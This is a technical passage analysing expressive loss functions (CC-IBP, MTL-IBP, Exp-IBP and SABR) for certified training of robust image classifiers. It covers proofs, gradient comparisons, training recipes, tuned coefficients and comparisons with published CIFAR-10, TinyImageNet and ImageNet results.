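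$$\ln L_\alpha^{\text{Exp}} = (1-\alpha)\ln A + \alpha \ln U, \qquad L_\alpha^{\text{Exp}} = A^{1-\alpha}\,U^{\alpha}.$$

The logarithm of this loss is again a straight line that never decreases, and the exponential function preserves both continuity and order. The argument requires losses above zero. Cross-entropy is always positive because it is the logarithm of 1 plus a positive number. The hinge loss can break continuity because it equals zero once every margin exceeds 1. If the attack gave a loss of zero while the interval bound gave a positive loss, the geometric mean would stay at zero for every α below 1 and then jump to $U$ at α = 1.

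### Which loss is larger at the same coefficient

The same α means different things in the three formulas. De Palma and colleagues proved two inequalities, which hold for every α:

$$L_\alpha^{\text{CC}} \le L_\alpha^{\text{MTL}}, \qquad L_\alpha^{\text{Exp}} \le L_\alpha^{\text{MTL}}.$$

The inequality for CC-IBP follows from the convexity of cross-entropy. A convex function evaluated at an average is never larger than the average of its values. CC-IBP evaluates cross-entropy at the averaged margins, while MTL-IBP averages the two cross-entropy values. Cross-entropy is convex in the margins because its second derivative along any direction is a variance, which cannot be negative.

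The inequality for Exp-IBP comes from the concavity of the logarithm, which reverses the comparison:

$$\ln\big((1-\alpha)A + \alpha U\big) \ge (1-\alpha)\ln A + \alpha\ln U.$$

Exponentiating both sides gives MTL-IBP on the left and Exp-IBP on the right. This is the familiar fact that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights.

De Palma and colleagues do not prove an inequality between CC-IBP and Exp-IBP, and none holds in general. With two classes, there is only one margin, and Exp-IBP never exceeds CC-IBP because the logarithm of the loss is concave in that margin. Let $q$ be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is $-\ln q$, and its first and second derivatives with respect to the margin are $-(1-q)$ and $q(1-q)$. The logarithm is concave if the loss times its second derivative never exceeds the square of its first derivative.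 This condition simplifies to $-q\ln q \le 1 - q$, which is true for every $q$ between 0 and 1.

With three classes, the CC-IBP loss can instead be smaller than the Exp-IBP loss. For example, if the attacked margins are −3 and 3 and the interval bounds on them are both −3, then at α = 1/2 the CC-IBP loss is 3.09 and the Exp-IBP loss is 3.37.

Because of these differences, each loss equals the true worst-case loss at a different α on the two-input network from the background section. After an FGSM attack, this α is 0.46 for MTL-IBP, 0.67 for CC-IBP and 0.72 for Exp-IBP. The coefficients that De Palma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 follow the same order, with 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, however, they chose 0.5 for all three. The inequalities explain why a value tuned for one loss may not suit another, but they don't give the best value for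 any of them.

### Why SABR qualifies, and a mixture with the ordinary loss does not

With λ in the role of α, SABR has the right loss at both ends by construction. The main step of the proof is to show that its small boxes are nested, so that each contains all the smaller ones. Consider a single coordinate, and suppose that the attack moved it up by $t$, where $0 \le t \le \varepsilon$. Clipping puts the centre of the small box at $\min(t, (1-\lambda)\varepsilon)$ above the original value. Adding and subtracting λε gives the two ends of the interval, measured from the original value:

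$$\text{upper end} = \min(t + \lambda\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon), \qquad \text{lower end} = \min(t - \lambda\varepsilon,\; (1-2\lambda)\varepsilon).$$

As λ grows, neither end of the interval moves inward, so the interval never shrinks. The case where the attack moved the coordinate down is symmetric.

Interval arithmetic preserves this nesting, so when IBP starts from a larger box, each interval it computes contains the corresponding interval from the smaller box. As λ grows, the lower bounds on the margins cannot increase, so the loss cannot decrease. Computing the ends of the box and running IBP involve only sums, products with fixed weights, minima and maxima. These operations are continuous, so the loss is continuous in λ.

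SABR is closer to CC-IBP than its construction suggests. Both lower the attacked margins by an amount that grows from zero to the full gap $d_i$. CC-IBP lowers each margin in proportion to α, while SABR lowers it by whatever amount the interval calculation produces, and the definition allows both. On the two-input network, with the attack at the worst corner, SABR reaches the IBP bound at λ = 0.5, while CC-IBP reaches it only at α = 1.

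The older mixture of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss, with α as the weight of the IBP loss, does not meet the definition. At α = 0 it is the ordinary loss, which is usually lower than the adversarial loss, and it can stay below the adversarial loss over much of the range of α. On the two-input network, with an attack that finds the worst corner, it stays below until α reaches about 0.49.

This exclusion depends on which attack defines the lower end. The unperturbed input lies in the box, so an "attack" that returned it unchanged would give a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss. With that attack, the mixture would be MTL-IBP and would satisfy every condition. The definition sets no minimum strength for the attack, but strength matters a great deal in practice. When De Palma and colleagues trained CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 without an attack, certified accuracy fell from 63.78% to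 38.80%, even though they had raised α to make verification easier.

### What the conditions leave open

The three conditions compare the values of losses at fixed weights, but training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which does not appear in the definition.

A contrived example shows how much this leaves open. The following family comes from no published paper, and its only purpose is to satisfy the definition in an unhelpful way:

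$$L_\alpha = \min\Big(U,\; A + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big) \text{ for } \alpha < 1, \qquad L_1 = U.$$

The fraction α/(1 − α) is 0 at α = 0 and grows continuously without bound as α approaches 1. The loss therefore starts at $A$, rises continuously until it reaches $U$, and stays there, so it meets all three conditions.

For a given image, if $A + \alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is below $U$, the loss is the adversarial loss plus a number that doesn't depend on the weights, so its gradient is the adversarial gradient. If the sum is above $U$, the gradient is that of the IBP loss. MTL-IBP instead adds the two gradients for every image whenever α is strictly between 0 and 1.

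Another drawback of this family is that the interval bound does not affect the gradient for images with a large gap between $U$ and $A$, which are the images with loose bounds. On the two-input network after an FGSM attack, the gap is 1.04, so the bound has no influence on the gradient until α exceeds 0.51. Different images in a batch can still fall on different sides of the switch, so the average gradient may include contributions from both losses. The loss might train badly or better than this suggests, and only an experiment could show which, because the definition does not distinguish it from MTL-IBP.

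Jovanović and colleagues, in their work on tight bounds, report a case in which loss values were a poor guide to training. DeepZ, a relaxation based on zonotopes, trained badly even though its bounds are fairly tight and continuous. They attribute this to DeepZ's high sensitivity from very early in training.

The definition also leaves open which bound to use. An average of the adversarial loss and a CROWN-based loss would be as expressive as MTL-IBP. De Palma and colleagues chose IBP because it takes little compute and is easier to optimise, neither of which is part of the definition. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reported in June 2026 that IBP-based methods still gave the best results, despite the loose bound. IBP also did better in an ablation in *Certified Training*, where replacing it with CROWN-IBP inside SABR reduced certified accuracy from 61.0%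 to 56.7% on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, while standard accuracy hardly changed. The ablation isn't a clean test of expressivity, because the proof for SABR relies on properties of interval arithmetic, and CROWN's bounds can jump as the box grows.

The definition also doesn't fix the scale of α. Replacing α with α² or α¹⁰ in any expressive loss gives another expressive loss, with the same losses at different values of α. The conditions can therefore hold whether α is easy to tune or its useful values all lie in a tiny interval. This matters in practice. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found that the best trade-offs for Exp-IBP lay in a small neighbourhood of α = 0.1.

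The loss is continuous in α at fixed weights, but the trained network may not vary continuously with α. A small change in a loss function can move its minimum a long way, and the optimiser may not find the minimum. The definition therefore does not imply that standard or certified accuracy changes smoothly with α, or that any intermediate network is better than those at the two ends.

### Training recipes that fall outside the definition

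One of De Palma and colleagues' training recipes does not strictly satisfy their definition of an expressive loss. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they computed the interval bounds over a radius of 2/255 but let the attack search a radius of 4.2/255, a value taken from IBP-R. They did this to give the attack more influence on the loss.

The attacked point can then lie outside the box that IBP bounds. The proofs for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP all rely on the attacked margins being no lower than the interval bounds, which can fail outside the box. On the two-input network, the same ratio of radii would let the attack reach (2.1, −2.1), where the margin is −4.15. The adversarial loss would be 4.17 and the IBP loss over the original box 1.14, so raising α from 0 to 1 would lower the loss instead of raising it. CC-IBP and Exp-IBP would still never exceed MTL-IBP, because the convexity and concavity arguments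 hold whichever of the two losses is larger.

How often this happens in real training is unclear, but it may be rare towards the end. IBP alone could not certify a single CIFAR-10 test image for the finished networks at 2/255. Bounds that loose probably put the IBP loss above the adversarial loss for most images, even with the stronger attack, but the proofs don't establish this. The problem doesn't arise on the other benchmarks. On MNIST, De Palma and colleagues also trained with enlarged radii, but they used the same radius for the attack and the bound.

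The original SABR recipe has a related problem at 2/255. It shrinks intervals by a factor of 0.8, after which they may no longer contain every value a neuron can take. Suppose that a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3 over the full box, and that the margin is 4 − ReLU(input). An attack that reaches 3 gives a margin of 1. With shrinking, IBP over the full box caps the neuron's output at 2.4 and gives a supposed lower bound of 1.6 on the margin. The loss at λ = 1 is then below the adversarial loss, which the definition forbids.

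These departures do not seem to have done harm. *Certified Training* also tested a version of SABR without the projection step, so the small box could stick out of the full one. On the first 1,000 test images, certified accuracy rose by 0.9 points and standard accuracy fell by 0.4. De Palma and colleagues later trained SABR at 2/255 with the whole loss computed over a radius of 4.2/255. This version satisfies the definition for the larger box, whereas their CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, with mismatched radii, may not. With α tuned the same way for all three, their certified accuracies were within 0.4 points of one another.

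De Palma and colleagues instead attribute SABR's performance in this run to expressivity. At this setting, the small box may lie well outside the region that the verifier will check, so SABR can hardly owe its success to covering the worst input in that region. The result does count against the original explanation of SABR. But the other two losses did equally well without a guarantee that they met the conditions, so the result supports the looser idea of an adjustable balance between attack and bound more than it supports the exact definition.

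### Expressive networks and expressive losses

Most theorems about "expressivity" in certified training concern networks rather than losses. In machine learning, the word usually refers to the range of functions a network can represent. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) adapted this meaning to verification in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They asked which functions a ReLU network can represent so that a given relaxation computes the exact output range on every input box.

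The absolute value function shows why this is difficult. A network can compute it as ReLU($x$) + ReLU(−$x$). For $x$ between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and 1, but IBP bounds the two terms separately and adds their ranges to get 0 to 2. An earlier result, cited by Baader and colleagues, shows that IBP cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes the absolute value. Baader and colleagues proved that every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable has a network that IBP analyses exactly. They also proved that tighter relaxations can do the same for convex functions of one variable, such as the absolute value. With two variables, no relaxation that treats neurons one at a time can exactly analyse a ReLU network for even the maximum of $x$ and $y$.

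These results limit exactness, but for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP ranges that are correct to within that error. That network may be very large. Changing α does not affect these results, because the architecture can represent the same functions at every α. It only influences which of those functions training produces.

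No comparable theorem shows that an expressive loss produces an accurate or certifiable network. In their abstract, De Palma and colleagues "hypothesize" that expressivity is key to the best results, and they offer experiments in support. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) restates the definition and describes expressivity as crucial for performance, again on the basis of those experiments.

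The hypothesis combines two independent claims, that a loss needs the whole range between the adversarial loss and the interval-bound loss to do well, and that the formula makes little difference once that range is available. It is hard to believe that the second claim holds for every family the definition admits, including the contrived one above. De Palma and colleagues tested it on CC-IBP, MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and SABR. In all four, the interval bound influences the gradient at every intermediate setting, which the definition does not require.

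## How the three losses are computed and how they pull on the weights

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP use the same attack and the same interval bounds, and their code differs only in the line that combines the two. That line sets how much of each training step goes into tightening the bounds. At the same α, this amount can differ between the three losses by a factor of 60.

### One training step

For each batch of images, De Palma and colleagues compute the loss in four steps:

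1. Attack each image to find a point $x_{\text{adv}}$.
2. Run the network on $x_{\text{adv}}$ to get the attacked margins, and run IBP on the box around the original image to get their lower bounds.
3. Combine the two with the formula for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP.
4. Add $\gamma\|\theta\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights times a small coefficient γ.

The optimiser then computes the gradient and updates the weights. As in ordinary adversarial training, it treats the attacked point as a constant. The penalty in step 4 limits overfitting and also tightens the bounds, because IBP multiplies interval widths by the absolute values of the weights at every layer.

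### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes, so each image has a single margin. The attack leaves a margin of $a = 2$, so it fails, but IBP can only guarantee a margin of $b = -8$. Such a gap is typical of small radii, where IBP alone is too loose to prove anything. The adversarial loss is $A = \ln(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.127$ and the IBP loss is $U = \ln(1 + e^{8}) = 8.000$.

| Loss | α = 0.01 | α = 0.5 |
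|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.139 | 3.049 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.206 | 4.064 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.132 | 1.008 |

At α = 0.01, CC-IBP's averaged margin is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 8 = 1.9, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.139. MTL-IBP adds 0.08, which is 1% of the IBP loss $U$, to 99% of the adversarial loss $A$. Exp-IBP multiplies $A^{0.99}$ by $U^{0.01}$. Since $8^{0.01}$ is only 1.02, the IBP loss has little effect on the result.

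### The pull on each margin

Training depends on the gradients of these losses more than on their values. Call the rate at which a loss falls as a margin rises the pull on that margin. If the pulls on $a$ and $b$ are $g_a$ and $g_b$, the chain rule gives the direction in which gradient descent moves the weights:

$$-\nabla_\theta L = g_a \nabla_\theta a + g_b \nabla_\theta b.$$

Let $p(z) = 1/(1 + e^{z})$, the probability of the wrong class at margin $z$. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the margin is $-p(z)$, so the pulls are:

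| Loss | Pull on the attacked margin | Pull on the IBP margin |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | $(1-\alpha)\,p(m)$, with $m = (1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$ | $\alpha\,p(m)$ |
| MTL-IBP | $(1-\alpha)\,p(a)$ | $\alpha\,p(b)$ |
| Exp-IBP | $(1-\alpha)(U/A)^{\alpha}\,p(a)$ | $\alpha(A/U)^{1-\alpha}\,p(b)$ |

At α = 0.01, the pull on the attacked margin is similar for all three: 0.129 for CC-IBP, 0.118 for MTL-IBP and 0.123 for Exp-IBP. The pull on the IBP margin is 0.0013 for CC-IBP, 0.0100 for MTL-IBP and 0.00017 for Exp-IBP.

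In CC-IBP both pulls contain the same factor $p(m)$, so the pull on the IBP margin is always α/(1 − α) times the pull on the attacked margin. With more than two classes, the same ratio holds for each wrong class, and the shared factor is the probability of that class at the averaged margins.

MTL-IBP has no such fixed ratio, because $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ come from different margins. In the example, $p(b)$ is 8.4 times $p(a)$, which makes the ratio 8.4 times as large as in CC-IBP. The difference grows when the attack fails by a wider margin. With $b$ still at −8 and α at 0.01, the pull on the IBP margin is:

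| Attacked margin | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0089 | 0.0100 | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0100 | 0.00017 |
| 6 | 0.00003 | 0.0100 | 0.000003 |

With MTL-IBP, images that easily resist the attack contribute as much to tightening the bounds as images that the attack defeats. With the other two losses, the resistant images contribute almost nothing. De Palma and colleagues drew a similar contrast between CC-IBP and MTL-IBP from the formulas, and concluded that MTL-IBP generally puts more emphasis on verifiability.

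Exp-IBP has the same two gradients as MTL-IBP, with weights that depend on the current losses. Dividing one weight by the other gives the α′ at which MTL-IBP would balance them identically:

$$\frac{\alpha'}{1-\alpha'} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{A}{U}.$$

In the example, $U$ is 63 times $A$, so Exp-IBP at α = 0.5 balances the two gradients as MTL-IBP does with a coefficient α′ of about 0.016. As the bounds tighten, $A/U$ rises towards 1 and α′ rises towards α, so Exp-IBP puts more weight on the bound even though α stays fixed.

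### From margins to weights

A small pull on the IBP margin can still have a large effect, because the IBP margin often changes more than the attacked margin when the weights change. For example, scaling up the last layer, including its biases, by 1% raises the attacked margin from 2 to 2.02, which lowers the adversarial loss, but takes the IBP margin from −8 to −8.08, which raises the IBP loss. Scaling up the layer lowers each of the three expressive losses when α is small and raises it when α is large. The switch comes at α = 0.029 for MTL-IBP, 0.2 for CC-IBP and 0.65 for Exp-IBP.

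The tuned coefficients for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (0.004, 0.01 and 0.095) are in the same order. With these values, the pulls on the IBP margin in the example become 0.0040, 0.0013 and 0.0022. The largest is about three times the smallest, compared with 60 times at a common α of 0.01. Tuning each loss separately removed most of the difference in pull, at least for an image like this one.

The three tuned losses can't all weight the adversarial and IBP gradients in the same ratio on every image. The ratio is the same for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP only when the IBP loss is about 26 times the adversarial loss. It is the same for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP when the attacked margin is about 0.4 and the IBP margin is very low.

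### Very loose bounds

The rescaling in Exp-IBP matters most when the IBP loss is very large. In a ten-layer network, doubling every weight can multiply the interval widths, and with them the IBP loss, by about $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The second term of MTL-IBP then grows by the same factor, while Exp-IBP at α = 0.1 grows only by a factor of $1{,}024^{0.1} = 2$ if the adversarial loss stays the same.

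De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found this difference in practice in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a short schedule common in adversarial training, with no warm-up or limit on gradient size. They tuned both losses to certify as many images as possible with IBP. Exp-IBP reached almost 20% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP certified practically nothing. Plots of the losses for a deep toy network suggest why. At small α, MTL-IBP was nearly flat where the IBP loss was large, so it did little to reduce that loss. At larger α, it grew explosively with the bounds, which makes training unstable. On a shallow toy network, MTL-IBP could be made to behave much like Exp-IBP. Certified training normally uses a fairly shallow network and several measures that keep the bounds small, which is probably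 why the choice of loss matters less there.

### The training recipe

Most of those measures come from Shi and colleagues, whose initial weights and two penalties De Palma and colleagues use with the CNN7 network. Training then has three phases:

- **Warm-up.** The network trains on the ordinary loss, for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on every dataset except MNIST, which has no warm-up.
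- **Ramp-up.** The radius grows from zero to its target over 20 or 80 epochs, for the attack and the bound together. Shi and colleagues used the word "warm-up" for this phase.
- **Full radius.** The radius stays at its target, and the learning rate falls to a fifth of its value twice near the end.

The penalties of Shi and colleagues apply in the first two phases, and the ℓ1 penalty applies throughout. The optimiser scales down any gradient whose size exceeds 10.

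The coefficient α stays constant throughout, whereas Gowal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues changed their mixing weights on a schedule. Growing the radius already makes the transition gradual. At a radius of zero, the box contains only the original image, so the adversarial loss, the IBP loss and every mixture of them equal the ordinary loss. These losses move apart in value as the box grows.

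On every benchmark except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the attack is FGSM from a random starting point in the box. It takes one step of ten times the radius and clips the result to the box. Any step longer than twice the radius has the same effect, because it moves each coordinate to the edge of the box from any starting point. The random start therefore only changes where the attack computes the gradient. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the attack is PGD with eight steps over the enlarged radius of 4.2/255.

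### Batch normalisation

During training, each batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed from the current batch. Once these are fixed, the layer is linear and IBP can propagate bounds through it. But the original images and the attacked ones have different means and standard deviations, so the programmer must choose which to use.

Shi and colleagues computed the bounds with statistics from the original images. De Palma and colleagues use statistics from the attacked images for both the attacked margins and the bounds. Using one set matters for the theory because, with two, the attacked margin and its supposed lower bound would belong to slightly different functions, and the adversarial loss could exceed the IBP loss.

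The attack runs with the network in evaluation mode, where batch normalisation uses averages accumulated over earlier batches. The attack therefore searches a slightly different function from the one in the loss. This may weaken it, but the point it finds is still in the box, so the loss at that point is a valid lower bound. Mao and colleagues later changed their attacks to use the current batch's statistics. For the finished network, De Palma and colleagues use averages gathered from both original and attacked images.

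### Tuned settings

De Palma and colleagues mainly tuned α and the ℓ1 coefficient. They searched by hand, first choosing an order of magnitude and then a leading digit. Cells with several values list them for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, in that order. There are no Exp-IBP results for MNIST.

| Setting | α | ℓ1 coefficient, in millionths | Attack steps | Epochs | Ramp-up epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
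| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.01 / – | 2 / 10 / – | 1 | 70 | 20 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.08 / – | 3 / 1 / – | 1 | 70 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 / 0.004 / 0.095 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 8 | 160 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.1 / 0 | 1 | 260 | 80 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 1 | 160 | 80 |
| ImageNet (64 × 64), 1/255 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 1 | 80 | 20 |

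For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, α is larger at the larger radius. Branch and bound can prove less at large radii, so the network has to be easier to verify.

The three losses differ much less when the bounds are tight, which helps explain why the values at 8/255 are identical despite the large differences in the worked example. If the attacked margin is 2 and the IBP margin is 1 instead of −8, the losses at α = 0.5 are 0.201 for CC-IBP, 0.220 for MTL-IBP and 0.199 for Exp-IBP. The bounds are fairly tight for the networks trained at 8/255. On the MTL-IBP network, interval bounds alone certified 34.6% of the test images, compared with 35.4% with branch and bound.

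This explanation doesn't cover every row. On TinyImageNet the interval bounds are very loose, yet CC-IBP and MTL-IBP use the same α, perhaps because the manual search was coarse. On the shrunken ImageNet, 0.05 was the smallest α for which De Palma and colleagues attempted branch and bound, because verification was so computationally demanding. They suspected that smaller values would give better trade-offs.

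Later evidence suggests that other training settings were also worth tuning. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* searched over all the main settings at once and estimated how much each one affected the results. For MTL-IBP, α was very important on every benchmark, and the training and attack radii also mattered on many of them. Better results at 2/255 came partly from a longer warm-up (the search allowed up to five epochs). On TinyImageNet, the most important changes were a smaller α and rescaled radii.

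### MTL-IBP as a multi-task problem

MTL-IBP takes its name from multi-task learning, which trains one network on several objectives at once. Scalarisation is that field's term for minimising a fixed weighted sum of losses.

If weights θ minimise the scalarised loss $(1-\alpha)A + \alpha U$, averaged over the data, for some α strictly between 0 and 1, they give a point on the Pareto front of the two losses. No other weights can be at least as good on both losses and better on one, because their weighted sum would then be lower. If both losses are convex in the weights, varying α reaches the whole front. Neural network losses aren't convex, so some points may be out of reach, and the optimiser may not find the minimum anyway. The guarantee also applies only to the training losses, which are indirectly related to standard and certified accuracy.

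Only experiments can show whether these gaps matter in practice. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared scalarisation with several optimisers that adjust the balance between tasks during training. In one experiment, small models learned to translate English into both French and Chinese. The 54 models trained with nine fixed weightings and six learning rates traced out a trade-off front. Every specialised optimiser matched that front, but none improved on it. In most runs, the weights these optimisers were supposed to adapt hardly changed. Xin and colleagues attributed many of the gains reported earlier to poorly tuned baselines.

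*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) went further and used the plain sum of the losses, with every weight equal to 1. With standard regularisation and stabilisation, no specialised optimiser consistently beat it on three image benchmarks or on simulated robot control. The paper suggests that the specialised optimisers work partly as regularisers, because they can stop before the sum reaches a minimum. One such optimiser, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient, as Fan and Li's AdvIBP does. With two tasks, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if one is much larger and a descent step on its loss would still reduce the sum. The projection in AdvIBP also gives zero there.

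Exp-IBP is related to IMTL, another optimiser in this comparison. Part of IMTL learns a scale $s_i$ for each task by minimising $\sum_i (e^{s_i} L_i - s_i)$. For given losses, the best scale is $s_i = -\ln L_i$, which reduces the sum to $\sum_i (1 + \ln L_i)$. With two tasks, minimising this is the same as minimising the geometric mean of the two losses. Exp-IBP at α = 0.5 does the same, except that IMTL uses losses averaged over many examples. Exp-IBP is thus an adaptive weighting scheme with an adjustable coefficient, while MTL-IBP is pure scalarisation.

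Xin and colleagues and Kurin and colleagues disagree on how much the weights matter, and neither group tested certified training. The tuned values for certified training favour the view of Xin and colleagues that the weights need tuning, since equal weights suit CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but are far from the 0.004 chosen at 2/255. Other results support Kurin and colleagues' emphasis on regularisation. At 8/255, Fan and Li's equally weighted baseline reached 26.22% certified accuracy with IBP. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.6% with the same ratio, above the 33.43% reported for AdvIBP itself, so the improvement over the baseline must come from the rest of the training. They attribute it to the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues, and to the layer-by-layer procedure that Fan and Li used for the baseline.

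### Training time

Training takes practically the same time with each of the three losses, because combining the attack and the bound takes almost no time compared with computing them. On TinyImageNet, with the same graphics card, training took just under 13 hours with each loss (46,000 seconds for CC-IBP, 45,700 for MTL-IBP and 45,900 for Exp-IBP).

The attack has a larger effect on runtime. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP took 9,400 seconds with no attack, 10,800 with a single step and 17,700 with eight. The single step added about 15% to the runtime without an attack, and eight steps added almost 90%.

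Comparisons with other methods are rougher because the published times come from different hardware. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they are 17,600 seconds for MTL-IBP, 141,000 for STAPS and 528,000 for AdvIBP. The thirtyfold difference between AdvIBP and MTL-IBP is probably too large for hardware alone to explain. It also makes MTL-IBP much faster to tune, since the time for one AdvIBP run would be enough to train MTL-IBP with 30 different values of α.

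## Comparisons with previously published results

De Palma and colleagues first tested their hypothesis with the field's usual comparison. They tuned CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP on each benchmark, chose one network per loss, and compared its standard and certified accuracies with the best figures in other papers. If such simple losses could match more elaborate methods, the adjustable range was probably what mattered.

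The table gives the main figures, with those for STAPS, SABR, CROWN-IBP, IBP and SortNet taken from earlier papers. All the figures date from 2024 or earlier, and re-tuned versions of the same methods have since surpassed most of the results for ReLU networks.

| Setting | Method | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 80.09 | 63.78 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 |
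| | Exp-IBP | 80.61 | 61.65 |
| | STAPS | 79.76 | 62.98 |
| | SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 53.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 53.71 | 35.27 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 | 35.44 |
| | SABR | 52.38 | 35.13 |
| | IBP | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 38.61 | 26.39 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 | 26.09 |
| | Exp-IBP | 38.71 | 26.18 |
| | STAPS | 28.98 | 22.16 |
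| | SABR | 28.85 | 20.46 |
| ImageNet (64 × 64), 1/255 | CC-IBP | 19.62 | 11.87 |
| | MTL-IBP | 20.15 | 12.13 |
| | Exp-IBP | 22.73 | 13.30 |
| | SortNet | 14.79 | 9.54 |

### Small gains on CIFAR-10 and large ones on TinyImageNet

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP slightly beat STAPS in both standard and certified accuracy. CC-IBP is ahead by 0.3 and 0.8 points, respectively. At 8/255, the four ReLU methods in the table, including plain IBP, are within half a point of one another in certified accuracy. They differ more in standard accuracy, where MTL-IBP is 4.4 points above IBP, although SABR had already achieved most of that gain.

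The methods differ even less on MNIST. At ε = 0.1, CC-IBP reached 98.43% certified accuracy, against 98.39% for TAPS. At ε = 0.3, MTL-IBP reached 93.62%, below the 93.85% published for SABR on a network four times as wide. De Palma and colleagues attribute the small differences to the dataset's simplicity.

The new losses stand out most on TinyImageNet, where CC-IBP beats STAPS by 9.6 points in standard accuracy and 4.2 points in certified accuracy. It beats SABR by even more, 9.8 and 5.9 points, which raises doubt about the hypothesis because SABR is also an expressive loss. If an adjustable range were enough for good results, SABR should have done about as well as CC-IBP.

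The published SABR network was probably poorly tuned for this dataset, since SABR nearly matched CC-IBP once De Palma and colleagues tuned it themselves. If so, the result doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but the most impressive gap in the table is mostly due to tuning. The comparison doesn't rule out the same problem with the published STAPS figure.

### SortNet and the limits of changing the loss

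SortNet, a specialised architecture that Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the best result at 8/255. In its basic form, each neuron shifts its inputs, sorts their absolute values and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so a neuron's output never changes by more than the largest change in any of its inputs. The same bound holds when such layers are stacked. A perturbation of radius ε can therefore move each class score by at most ε and each margin by at most 2ε, so any correctly classified image whose margins all exceed 2ε is provably robust, without the need for branch and bound.

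At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 5 points higher than MTL-IBP's, and its standard accuracy is 1.5 points higher. The certified gap is about ten times the spread among the ReLU methods in the table, so at this radius a change of architecture affected certified accuracy far more than any change of loss. An expressive loss was therefore not enough to reach the best certified accuracy then available. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which concerns losses, and De Palma and colleagues limit their claim on this point to ReLU networks.

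SortNet has no such advantage on the other benchmarks. On downscaled ImageNet, Exp-IBP beats it by 7.9 points in standard accuracy and 3.8 points in certified accuracy. SortNet is also slightly behind both CC-IBP and MTL-IBP on MNIST at both radii.

### The same average in two training pipelines

Published figures can mislead readers about how well even a single loss formula performs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Fan and Li's equally weighted baseline reached 26.22% certified accuracy when verified with IBP. MTL-IBP scored 8.4 points higher with the same ratio of losses and the same verifier.

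The rest of the training differed. The two networks have nearly the same convolutional and fully connected layers, but only De Palma and colleagues' network uses batch normalisation. Fan and Li also trained in stages, as in COLT. On CIFAR-10 they used 3,200 epochs per stage, while De Palma and colleagues trained for 260 epochs in total.

It is less clear which of these differences mattered most. De Palma and colleagues point to the training aids of Shi and colleagues and to the staged training. With plain IBP at this radius, those aids and full batch normalisation together lowered the verified error by 3.9 points, less than half of the difference here. They may therefore explain only part of it, unless they help a mixed loss more than they help IBP. Fan and Li found that staged training improved the certified robustness of AdvIBP, mostly in the first two layers. It could still have hurt the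 baseline, but their result makes this explanation less convincing.

The difference, whatever its cause, is as large as the improvements that papers in this field report for new methods. In Fan and Li's pipeline, AdvIBP's adaptive weights added 7.2 points, less than the newer recipe gained with fixed weights. Anyone who had used 26.22% as the result for simple averaging would have placed it almost nine points below SABR, and would probably have attributed the gap to the formula.

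### Borrowed baselines

Mao and colleagues criticise comparisons with previously published results. Researchers quote earlier numbers because retraining and verifying every competing method takes a lot of compute, but those numbers come from different verifiers with different time limits. Mao and colleagues also argue that researchers systematically under-tune the methods they test, which makes the state of the art look weaker than it is.

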